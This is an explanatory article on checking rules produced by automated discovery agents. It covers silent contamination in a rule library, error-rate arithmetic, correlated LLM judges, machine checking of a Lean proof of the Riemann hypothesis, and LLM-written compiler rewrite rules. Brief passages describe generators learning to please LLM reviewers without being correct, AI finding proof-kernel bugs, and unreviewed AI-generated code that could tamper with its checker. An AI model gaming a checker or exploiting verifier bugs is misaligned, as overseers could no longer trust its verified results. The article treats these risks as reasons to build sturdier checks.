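# Verifying the output of automated discovery agents: how machine-generated rules contaminate a system, and the guardrails against it

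## What discovery agents produce and why it is hard to check

A discovery agent is a program that repeatedly proposes new rules, tests them and stores the ones that pass, with little or no human review of each. A rule here is any stored, reusable statement of the form "when this pattern occurs, do or conclude that", such as a simplification that a compiler applies to code or a signature that flags a suspicious login. Most discovery agents now use a large language model (LLM) to write the proposals, but Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, trace the idea to the "Robot Scientist" of two decades ago, which ran its own cycle of hypothesis, experiment and interpretation in yeast genomics. It logged its hypotheses in a form other programs could read, so an outsider could audit each claim. Most later systems no longer do this. Of the 24 working systems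 in the survey, 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

Agents also produce more than people can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that aimed to double its output of code changes with AI. Output roughly doubled, and so did the load on each reviewer. Automated review soon covered more of the changes than human review did. When nobody reads each item, the quality of what an agent adds depends on automatic checks.

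### The loop

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics and programming problems, is a well-known example. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system keeps a population of programs and uses an LLM to alter some of the better ones. Fixed code runs each new program and gives it a score, such as the number of edges in a graph the program has built. The next round starts from the high-scoring programs.

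*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) describes something closer to a rule library, the shared store that other programs, people or later runs rely on. An LLM writes a list of rules, and a program called PRISM checks it on a few training instances. If the list fails, the LLM receives a report of where and why. A list that passes goes into the library, but the system checks it again on each new instance and looks for another verified list if it no longer holds.

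A small invented library shows the parts. Suppose a company merges the invoices of its London and Boston offices. London writes 25 March as 25/03/2021 and Boston writes it as 03/25/2021. An agent looks for rules that turn every date into one format, and proposes three:

- Rule A: when exactly one of the first two numbers is above 12, read that number as the day.
- Rule B: when both numbers are 12 or lower, read the first as the day.
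- Rule C: when the month is a word and the year has four digits, read the remaining number as the day.

All three are still candidate rules, meaning that no check has accepted them. The checker, which decides whether to admit a rule, can be a proof checker, a test suite, a person or an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's output). Here the checker compares each rule's results with the dates a clerk typed in by hand for 400 invoices, all of which happen to come from London. A and B pass and become admitted rules. C fails because the clerk mistyped one date.

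Rule A is sound because, within its stated conditions, it never leads from something true to something false. Rule B is unsound because Boston writes 4 March as 03/04/2021, and B turns that into 3 April. The checker produced a false positive when it accepted B and a false negative when it rejected C, which was sound. Some checkers allow false negatives for the sake of safety. *Equality saturation theory exploration à la carte* (2026), a paper on algebraic rewrite rules, treats LLM-written rules as untrusted until a program derives them from rules that people already trust. This discards any sound rule that the program cannot derive, along with the unsound ones.

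Testing B on held-out data, as is usually advised, means using records the agent could neither see nor optimise against. This reveals whether the agent has fitted its rules to the 400 test invoices. But if the held-out invoices also come from London, the test can't show whether B works elsewhere.

When Rule B misreads 4 March as 3 April, nothing crashes, because both are valid dates. The company tracks the share of invoices with a readable date, and that share looks excellent. Some months later, the agent runs again on the cleaned table and finds that many Boston customers seem to pay before they receive an invoice. It proposes Rule D, which books any payment that precedes its invoice as a deposit. The checker compares D with the cleaned table, and D passes.

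This is silent contamination, in which the effects of a wrong rule spread after it is admitted, without an error message or a visible drop in the reported metric. Even after B is corrected, D stays in the library and the false deposits stay in the accounts, unless the company has kept provenance, a record of where each rule and entry came from, the evidence for it, and what else depends on it.

### Three failures, and why a count shows none of them

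The checker failed when it admitted B. The next failure was in the shared table, and a better checker for later rules would not have fixed it because the evidence itself was already corrupted.

Experiments on agents with a memory show the same spread. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how a wrong stored record misleads an agent on a later task, and the agent then stores the faulty result as a new record. When the experimenters put noise into the starting memory of AgentDriver, a driving agent, performance fell rapidly within 500 runs, even though nothing further entered the memory. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) separates two stages. An error propagates when it affects behaviour, and it reproduces when it influences a newly written rule. The false deposits are an example of propagation, and Rule D is an example of reproduction. The distinction matters for repair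 because deleting the original error stops only the effects that still come directly from it.

A third failure lies in the agent, which may do good work on a task once and bad work on the same task the next time. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent in an identical configuration. The overall score averaged 67.3 out of 100 with a standard deviation below 1, which hid the variation in individual results. Of 32 test points, 15 passed in every run, one failed in every run, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others.

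Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency separately from accuracy. If an agent solves a task in a share s of its attempts, the task scores (2s − 1)², and the agent's consistency is the average score over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. Across 15 models, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which includes consistency. For a rule library, this means that one good batch of rules is weak evidence that the next batch will be good.

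Developers of discovery agents like to report how many rules an agent has found, but the count does not show whether the rules are sound or whether the agent is steady or erratic. In the invented library, it rose from two to three when D arrived, as it would have for a sound rule. Even a library of good rules can get worse to use as it grows. In *TellOnce* (2026), a study of coding agents that store users' corrections as rules, the system retrieved 93.3% of the relevant rules when it held 47 rules and 80.0% when it held 497. The share of retrieved rules that were relevant fell from 84.8% to 70.2%.

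The company that He and colleagues studied had the same trouble with its chosen metric, merged code changes per engineer. The metric captured the speed-up but not the growing share of human reviews that were approvals without comment. Reversals and later fixes stayed flat, so the code may well have been fine, but the number of merged changes could not have shown whether it was.

### How many errors survive the checker

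The figure that does matter is the residual error rate, the share of admitted rules that are wrong. Three quantities determine it. Let p be the share of candidates that are wrong, b the share of wrong candidates that the checker misses, and a the share of good candidates that it rejects. Wrong rules then enter the library at the rate pb, and good rules at the rate (1 − p)(1 − a). So:

residual error rate = pb / (pb + (1 − p)(1 − a))

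Take 10,000 candidates, with p = 20%, b = 10% and a = 5%:

| | Candidates | Enter the library | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2,000 | 200 | 1,800 |
| Good | 8,000 | 7,600 | 400 |
| Total | 10,000 | 7,800 | 2,200 |

The checker lowers the error rate from 20% to 2.6% (200 of 7,800 rules), but those 200 wrong rules remain in service. Without the checker, the library would contain 10,000 rules, 2,000 of them wrong.

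In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) expresses the same calculation as odds. Before the check, good candidates outnumber wrong ones by 4 to 1. A good candidate passes with probability 0.95 and a wrong one with probability 0.10, so the check multiplies the odds by 9.5, to 38 to 1. The multiplier is a property of the checker, and it limits how much one check can improve the odds. A second check of equal quality multiplies the odds by 9.5 again, to 361 to 1, leaving an error rate of about 0.3%. But this calculation holds only if the second checker's mistakes are independent of the first's. If the second checker misses exactly the same wrong rules, it removes none of the 200 errors.

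Generating more candidates does not help either. An agent can keep trying until a candidate passes the checker, but *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) shows that the chance that the accepted answer is correct then settles at the checker's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. In the example, the precision is 97.4%.

The formula also makes the checker look more reliable than it is by treating b, the miss rate, as fixed. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs and filtered them with unit tests, which are small automatic checks on a program's output. The rate at which wrong programs passed was strongly correlated with the model's accuracy on a single attempt, so the miss rate depends on which model wrote the programs. It can also rise when a generator learns from the checker's verdicts. Ding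 and colleagues describe loops in which the generator picks up whatever a paired LLM reviewer rewards, such as confident phrasing, without becoming more correct.

The share of errors among the rules added to the library can also grow over time. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models a loop in which accepted results feed back into the generator, and identifies a "contamination trap". As easy discoveries run out, a growing share of the good candidates repeats what the library already holds. If only 100 of the 8,000 good candidates above are new, while all 2,000 wrong ones are new, the same checker adds 95 good rules and 200 wrong ones, so two thirds of the additions are errors. To bring the error share back to 2.6%, the checker would have to accept only one wrong candidate in 800, instead of one in ten.

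False positives corrupt what such a loop has stored, while false negatives slow it down. Avestimehr and colleagues add that accepting a wrong item can make the generator more likely to produce that item again. An agent therefore needs a stricter checker as it matures, but a checker that was good enough in the first month gives no signal when it no longer is.

### What a random inspection can show

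In practice nobody knows p, a or b exactly. The direct way to estimate the residual error rate is to have someone examine a random sample of the admitted rules.

Suppose an inspector examines n randomly drawn rules and finds nothing wrong. If the true error rate were r, each rule would be error-free with probability 1 − r, and all n would be error-free with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of r at which this probability falls to 5%. Setting (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) ≈ −2.996. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r is about 3/n.

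Medicine has used this rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. Thirty operations without a complication are compatible with a complication rate of nearly 10%.

To support the claim that under 1% of these rules are wrong, an inspector needs to check 299 rules without finding an error. Supporting "under 0.1%" takes 2,995. If one of the 299 is wrong, the inspector needs a sample of 473 rules with no second error. The sample has to be random, not just the first 299 rules in the file. Sampling without replacement from a finite library makes the bound slightly cautious, as *SignalCount* (2026) notes for a similar calculation.

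This works well for the library of 7,800 rules. With 200 wrong rules in the library, a sample of 299 would contain seven or eight of them on average, and the chance of drawing none is below one in 2,000. A careful person can read 299 rules in a few days, which is far better than trusting the count.

The bound only limits the number of wrong rules, though, and harm may be distributed quite differently. If one of the 7,800 rules touches every payment the company makes and is wrong, a random sample of 299 will miss it 96 times in 100. The inspector can then truthfully report an error rate under 1% while that rule stays in service. Sampling rules in proportion to how often they fire would help here, but not with a rule that fires once a year and does great damage.

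Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that tests that find no harm reveal little about rare harms. After 520 such tests, a harm rate of 0.1% is still 0.77 times as well supported as one of 0.05%, so the tests barely separate the two. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, similarly note that a model can look safe in a small trial and fail once it handles billions of requests.

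Kaur proposes deliberately searching for failures. In an illustrative calculation, a search reports a fault 90% of the time in a bad system and 10% of the time in an acceptable one. A single run that reports no fault then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 passive tests. Such searches may also make better use of scarce experts. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that confirming a suspected error is easier than finding one, because it requires judging only one spot rather than searching the whole solution.

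The other weakness of sampling is that the 3/n bound assumes the inspector recognises every wrong rule on sight. If the inspector overlooks a share m of the wrong rules, the bound becomes 3/(n(1 − m)). With m = 90%, finding no errors in 299 rules supports only the claim that under 10% of the library's rules are wrong. This share m is likely to be high, because the wrong rules in a library are the ones that got past a checker. For example, Rule B will seem natural to a London clerk who inspects it.

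LLM judges may share the errors of the LLM agents whose work they check. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. A model acting as judge therefore passed wrong answers that it would have given itself.

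Adding LLM judges to a panel improves checking less than their number suggests. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026) cites a measurement by Kohli in which a panel of nine judges provided about as much independent information as two. Using a different type of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between LLM judges and a separate class of models built to make decisions. LLM judges can still be useful, but a second opinion from a similar model should count for much less than the formula for independent checks suggests.

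### From strong checks to weak ones

How serious these problems are depends on what kind of check a field has. Ding and colleagues rank checks by whether passing guarantees that the claim is true and by how hard it is to pass without being right. Formal proof checkers rank highest, followed by executable tests, then physical experiments and simulators, then checks against cited sources. Learned scoring models rank lower, and human experts lower still, because an agent can mislead a person more easily than it can fool a well-made test. A model's own judgement ranks last.

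One result can depend on several of these. A proof checker can determine whether a proof is valid, but not whether the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant.

Eight cases run roughly from strong checks to weak ones. The first is the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026, followed by rewrite rules in program optimisers, the AI CUDA Engineer with its archive of program kernels, and reaction rules in chemistry. The fifth case, security detection rules, includes a Cloudflare outage. The sixth is Pythia, an optimising agent whose quality swings between iterations, and the seventh is the wrong annotations that protein databases copy from one another. Neither the Cloudflare outage nor the wrong annotations began with language-model agents. The rules that coding agents write for themselves come last because no reliable check exists when an agent stores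 them.

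## The Riemann hypothesis proof: checking 17 million lines by machine

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals 0) determine how the prime numbers are spread. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to find. According to the hypothesis, all the others lie on the vertical line in the complex plane with real part ½.

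Claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. This one came without a paper. Alpöge posted a four-page note and the proof itself, in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. It ran to about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Someone reading a line a second for eight hours a day would need more than a year and a half to get through it. Yet within about a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

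### How a proof checker works

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Writing one used to be slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on packing spheres, took about 20 work-years and came to some 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

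A Lean file mostly contains instructions for building a proof. Lean runs them and produces a proof term, an expression that specifies the logical rule or earlier theorem used in each step. A small program, the kernel, then computes what each piece of the term proves. If the whole term proves exactly the stated theorem, the kernel accepts it.

Take the theorem "if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold". The proof term takes a proof of "P and Q" and builds a pair from its second half followed by its first. The kernel computes that the second half proves Q and the first half proves P, so the pair proves "Q and P". If the term had kept the halves in their original order, it would have proved "P and Q", and the kernel would have rejected it even though the theorem is true.

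Long proofs work the same way. When a step uses an earlier theorem, the kernel looks up what that theorem states and checks that the term supplies everything it requires. Alpöge's proof reduces to about 1.5 million declarations (definitions and theorems) that the kernel can process one after another. The check is the same whether a careful mathematician or a guessing model wrote them. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, describes even the part of Lean that builds the terms as "untrusted by design".

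Mathlib resembles a rule library in that anyone can use any of its nearly 300,000 theorems in a new proof. A false positive here could do more damage than Rule B did to the invoices, because if the kernel accepted a contradiction, people could use it to prove any statement.

### Auditing the statement instead of the proof

The kernel cannot check whether a theorem states what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post from the week before Alpöge's release, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. If someone writes this in Lean for all natural numbers a, b and c, the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

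The statement is now false, so no proof of it will pass. A proof of its negation passes at once, with a, b and c set to 0 and n set to 3. Lean has then verified a "disproof of Fermat's Last Theorem" that is really a correct disproof of a different statement.

A slip in the other direction is harder to notice. Suppose the writer tries to exclude zero but types a < 0 instead of a > 0. No natural number is below 0, so the statement is true only because it covers no cases. The kernel accepts a one-line proof, and a file titled "Fermat's Last Theorem" compiles without a warning.

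Lean code published with a paper sometimes proves something other than the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many with Lean code. The Xena post considers 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that this code did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

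The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is one line in Mathlib: if zeta is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is ½.

The condition "s is not 1" shows why even one line needs care. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version assigns an arbitrary one. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a clause-by-clause reading of the statement, recounts that David Loeffler first announced the statement without this condition, and that two other mathematicians pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. The value is about −0.977, so the omission would have done no harm.

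The definitions used in a statement need checking too, since "zeta" means whatever the library defines it to mean. Loeffler and Michael Stoll built that definition and described it in the journal article *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). They used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a classical result on primes, which would have been difficult if the definition were badly wrong.

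Other theorems are much harder to audit. The AI company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of which are not in Mathlib. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on that list.

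Alpöge's release also proves four related theorems, including versions of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions similar to zeta. Three of these statements were written for the release, so fewer people had examined them beforehand. But a reader still needs to inspect only about twenty lines for all five theorems.

### Hidden assumptions and faulty kernels

A proof can also assume what it should prove. Lean lets an author declare any statement an axiom, or leave a gap with the placeholder "sorry". The usual defence is a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through earlier theorems. Three standard axioms of Lean's logic are harmless, and anything else on the list needs an explanation. The list is a very useful record of provenance because it includes even assumptions made thousands of files away.

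The kernel itself may have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about whole numbers, made with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof exploited two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to check part of a certain kind of definition, while nanoda checked that part but missed a wrong name elsewhere. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report, and nanoda's current version had already fixed its bug.

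Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared the second checker to a spare car that is towed everywhere and then breaks down along with the first. But two days later de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used a specialised AI to find further bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught every one. Because these bugs came from a deliberate search, they don't show how often nanoda would catch an error in a real project, but they do show that a second kernel can catch errors the first one misses.

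A third kernel may add less. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had ported that part of the code. Proof checkers can therefore make correlated errors, as LLM judges can.

Since October, Lean has also shipped with con-leche, a kernel that comes with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction. De Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the proof assumes ordinary set theory is consistent, and that the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs. Con-ron, a translation of con-leche into another language, reduces the risk from compiler bugs.

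### The checks on Alpöge's proof

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, started checking on the day of the release. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives these results from that evening:

| Check | What it guards against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Gaps and broken steps | No errors |
| List the axioms behind the five theorems | Hidden assumptions | Only the three standard axioms |
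| Compare Mathlib with the official copy | Altered definitions | All 8,322 files identical |
| Compare the five statements with a separate file of statements | Proof of a different theorem | All five match |
| Pass every file through Lean's kernel again | Steps that evaded the kernel during compilation | All accepted |
| Run nanoda on the whole proof | Bugs in Lean's kernel | Accepted in 28 minutes |
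| Run con-leche on the whole proof | Bugs in Lean's kernel and flaws in its logic | Accepted in just over 3 minutes |

The few problems were false negatives. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the proof because they did not support one of its definitions. Lean4lean reached its step limit on five files but accepted them after Sutherland raised it.

Compiling Lean code means running it, and hostile code could tamper with the machine checking it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. For this reason, nanoda and con-leche worked from an export of the proof, a 62-gigabyte data file with no executable code.

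Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he repeated the main checks at the University of Waterloo, starting from Alpöge's published archive, and that all of them finished without errors on 21 November. By then, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file. The proof could now be wrong only if every one of these kernels had missed the error.

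### What a shorter proof adds

Volunteers soon began trimming the code and cut it from 17.5 to 13.7 million lines. On 25 November Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a rewrite he made with colleagues and Claude. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and a more readable edition has about 300,000.

A rewrite can introduce new errors, so the checks had to start again. Rubinstein found that the compact edition compiled, used only the three standard axioms and passed six kernels. The six kernels amount to roughly three independent checks: two builds of Lean's official kernel and lean4lean, which follows it closely; con-leche and its translation, con-ron; and nanoda.

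The two releases also use different versions of Mathlib, which leaves a minor question open. Sutherland found differences in some of the lower-level definitions, and Artificial Wasteland reports that he had not formally checked that the versions were equivalent. Its own 32 theorems about what the statements mean passed under both, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the versions are equivalent.

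The rewrite makes the proof much easier to check, though it adds little to the certainty that the hypothesis is true. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that compiling the original took 21 hours on a powerful server, while the compact edition takes one or two hours on an ordinary machine with 12 processor cores. Far more people can now repeat the check instead of relying on someone else's report.

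A shorter proof should also be easier to understand, though the work of understanding it has barely begun. The day before the rewrite appeared, Williams (2026) wrote in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof was too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contained the new ideas mathematicians had hoped for. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models, but the guide still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

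Mathematicians can be sure that a theorem is true well before they can explain why, and progress on the readable edition may be slow from here. In *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, Dehaye (2026) found on 27 November that over 2,000 further changes to that edition had removed only 1.5% of the declarations the final theorem depends on. Dehaye, who once worked on the zeta function, still did not find the proof elegant.

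### Why complete checking was possible

Two conditions made this possible. The first was an exact statement of what had to be proved. Other people had written and published it more than a year before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could change it to fit what they had managed to prove. The invoice company has no such statement, because "read every date correctly" doesn't specify what an ambiguous date means.

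The second was a checker independent of the agent, though the separation was incomplete. Claude also wrote con-leche and its consistency proof, under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, and Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude to run their checks. But nobody had to trust Claude's word, because the official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, nanoda has a different author, and Sutherland published the files and commands so others could repeat the work.

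Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly told to. But AI has become very good at finding such bugs, so relying on a single kernel to check a proof would be unwise.

Few discovery agents work under both conditions. Agents that propose compiler rewrite rules come close, because a solver can often check a single rule against an exact definition of what the program should compute.

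## Rewrite rules in program optimisers: what one wrong rule does

A compiler turns human-readable code into instructions a processor can run. One part of it, the optimiser, replaces pieces of the program with more efficient ones that compute the same result. Each change follows a rewrite rule, which pairs a pattern with its replacement. For example, the rule x × 2 → x << 1 replaces a multiplication by two with a shift of the binary digits one place to the left, which is usually faster.

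Rules like this suit a discovery agent because optimisers need hundreds or thousands of them and people are slow to write them. A solver, a program that searches for values meeting a set of logical conditions or proves that none exist, can also often check a rule completely. But some optimisers are very sensitive to errors. In equality saturation, an increasingly popular technique, one wrong rule can make the optimiser treat every expression as equal to every other.

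### Keeping every version of an expression

A traditional optimiser overwrites the old expression with the new one, so the result depends on the order in which the rules run. For example, if the optimiser starts with (x × 2) / 2 and first changes x × 2 into x << 1, it is left with (x << 1) / 2, and a rule that cancels a multiplication by two against a division by two no longer matches.

Equality saturation keeps every expression it finds in an e-graph, a structure that groups equal expressions into classes. When a rule matches an expression, the optimiser adds the replacement to the e-graph and merges its class with the original's. After the shift rule has run, x × 2 and x << 1 share a class, so the cancelling rule can still match x × 2 and reduce the whole expression to x. The optimiser keeps applying its rules until they add nothing new or, more often, until it reaches a limit on time or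 size. It then picks the best expression, by a measure such as size or estimated running time, from the class that contains the original program.

An e-graph can hold a huge number of expressions because it builds them out of classes. It stores "a member of this class, plus 3" once, and that entry covers both (x × 2) + 3 and (x << 1) + 3. When two classes merge, larger expressions that differed only in those parts also become equal. This saves a great deal of work when the merge is correct, but the error from a wrong merge spreads to every expression that contains a member of either class.

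### How two plausible rules make everything equal

The rules a/a = 1 and 0/a = 0 both hold for every number except zero. But the e-graph might contain 0/0, for example if the program included (x − x) / (y − y) and other rules reduced the numerator and denominator to 0.

1. The rule a/a = 1 matches 0/0, with a = 0, so 0/0 joins the class of 1.
2. The rule 0/a = 0 also matches 0/0, so 0/0 joins the class of 0. The numbers 0 and 1 now share a class.
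3. Take any other expression x. The rule x = x × 1 puts x × 1 in the class of x.
4. Because 0 and 1 share a class, x × 1 and x × 0 are now the same entry.
5. The rule x × 0 = 0 merges that entry, and x along with it, into the class of 0.

Steps 3 to 5 work for every x, so the whole e-graph collapses into a single class. The optimiser then picks the best-scoring expression equal to the program, which may well be the constant 0.

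This is silent contamination, and the reported metric may even improve because the program has shrunk. The last three steps use only sound rules, so anyone tracing the result backwards would find mostly correct algebra. The collapse affects an e-graph as an accepted contradiction would affect Mathlib. *Equality saturation theory exploration à la carte* warns that one unsound rule can invalidate every equality in an e-graph.

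### How a program finds rules

That paper presents Enumo, a small programming language for building tools that infer rewrite rules. It starts from Ruler, a 2021 tool that works in four steps.

Ruler first enumerates expressions. With the variables a, b and c, the constants −1, 0 and 1, and six arithmetic operators, there are 162 expressions with at most one operator. Nesting operators two deep gives about 105,000, and three deep gives about 44 billion, so exhaustive search soon becomes impossible.

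Next, it computes each expression's value on a set of sample inputs and pairs up expressions that agree on every sample. These pairs are only candidate rules. If the samples for a were just 0 and 2, for instance, a × a would be paired with a + a, even though the two differ when a is 3.

A solver then looks for an input on which the two sides differ. If it proves that none exists, the rule is valid. For a × a = a + a, it would quickly find a = 3, where the sides are 9 and 6.

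The last step removes redundant rules. Suppose the library already contains x + y = y + x and x + 0 = x, and the next candidate is 0 + x = x. The tool puts 0 + x and x into a fresh e-graph and runs the existing rules. The first adds x + 0 to the class of 0 + x, and the second merges that class with the class of x. Both sides are now in the same class, so the existing rules can derive the candidate and the tool drops it. A smaller library is faster to run and easier to maintain.

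This step assumes that the library is sound. If the library can collapse, its rules could derive any candidate, so the tool might discard good new rules as redundant. Enumo's developers ran into a related problem when they compared their rules for fractions with those of Herbie, a program that rewrites formulas to reduce rounding errors. They could not finish testing which of their rules Herbie's could derive, because some of Herbie's rules are unsound.

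Ruler assumed that denominators were never zero, so it accepted rules like a/a = 1, which fails when a is zero. It relied on a special way of applying the rules to limit the resulting errors. Enumo's developers removed the assumption before comparing the two tools.

Enumo mainly adds a way for users to direct the search towards promising expressions. Its developers tested this on Halide, an image-processing language whose compiler relies on handwritten rules. Ruler managed only one round on Halide's large set of operators and found 90 rules, enough to derive 18 (2.5%) of 725 handwritten rules. A 141-line Enumo program found 840 rules, enough to derive 90.9% of the handwritten rules.

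### Adding the missing condition

The usual fix for a/a = 1 is to state when it applies. Enumo finds a version that puts the condition in the replacement: a/a → (if a ≠ 0 then 1, else a/a). For 0/0 the condition fails, so the replacement reduces to 0/0, and the optimiser merges 0/0 with itself. The rule for 0/a includes the same condition, so 0 and 1 stay in separate classes.

Enumo finds these rules by taking each candidate that the solver has refuted, using the denominator as a condition, and sending the guarded version back through the loop. A blind search would have to consider more than three million expressions of that size. An unsound rule may therefore only need a condition to become sound, which is a reason to keep rejected candidates.

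Conditions have drawbacks, however. Herbie can't use rules with separate side conditions, and some of its 358 expert-written rules are unsound on purpose. One replaces a + b with (a² − b²) / (a − b), which fails when a equals b but helps remove certain rounding errors. In tests on 170 formulas, Herbie's own rules still produced more accurate programs than Enumo's sound ones.

Herbie can tolerate unsound rules because it checks for wrong merges and recovers from them, and it keeps a rewritten formula only if its measured error is lower. Few optimisers check their output this way, so an unsound rule is much more dangerous in the others.

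Another safeguard is to keep undefined expressions out of the e-graph. When Enumo's developers searched for trigonometric rules, they excluded tan(π/2), which amounts to 1/0, so that they could safely keep some useful division rules. This works only while someone controls which expressions enter the e-graph, which isn't possible in a library that other programs use.

### Rules written by language models

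For the 2026 edition of the paper, the developers had LLMs propose rules directly. They sent each prompt twice to each of Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT 5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, and pooled the answers. The three subject areas were Halide, trigonometry, and exponentials with logarithms and roots.

The prompt defined rule inference, listed the permitted values and operators, and gave example rules. It also named the kinds of rule to cover, such as commutativity and distributivity for Halide or angle sums for trigonometry. It instructed the models to propose only rules that hold for every input where both sides are defined, and to write one per line without commentary.

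That wording allows the rule a/a = 1, which holds wherever both sides are defined because a/a has no value at zero. In trigonometry and exponentials, which include division, a model could therefore follow the instruction exactly and still propose a rule that collapses an e-graph containing 0/0.

For Halide, where the prompt did not include division, the developers translated each candidate rule into a solver query. The solver found 36 of the 977 candidates (3.7%) to be unsound. Even an error rate this low is a problem, because a single unsound rule could be enough to ruin every result.

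A person reading a sample could easily have missed the problem. Suppose an inspector draws 50 of the 977 candidates at random and recognises every wrong rule on sight. The chance that the sample contains none of the 36 is

(941/977) × (940/976) × … × (892/928) ≈ 0.15

So the inspector would find nothing wrong about 15% of the time. A sample of 77 rules would reduce that chance to below 5%, but it would contain only about three of the wrong rules on average, leaving the other 33 in the library. Sampling can estimate an error rate, but if even one wrong rule is unacceptable, every rule needs to be checked.

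The developers then removed redundant rules and prompted the models again, listing the rules found so far and asking for missing ones. After validation and more pruning, 370 rules remained. They could derive 94.3% of Halide's 725 handwritten rules, slightly more than the 840 rules from the guided search could. Neither set could derive every rule in the other, so the two methods complement each other.

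A variant of the experiment again shows that the number of rules is a poor measure of a rule set's usefulness. The models wrote about 5,900 valid expressions instead of rules, and Enumo searched the expressions for equal pairs. This produced 2,181 rules, almost six times as many as before, but they could derive only 28.1% of the handwritten ones.

### When no solver can decide

For trigonometry and exponentials, no general procedure can decide whether a rule is valid, so the developers accepted a candidate rule as sound only if they could derive the equality of its two sides from a set of trusted rules. For trigonometry, that set consisted of arithmetic rules, 15 handwritten rules about the complex exponential function, and 18 rules that define sine, cosine and tangent in terms of it.

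A sound rule merges only equal expressions. If every trusted rule is sound, every chain of merges also joins only equal expressions. So if the two sides of a candidate rule end up in the same class, they are equal and the candidate is sound.

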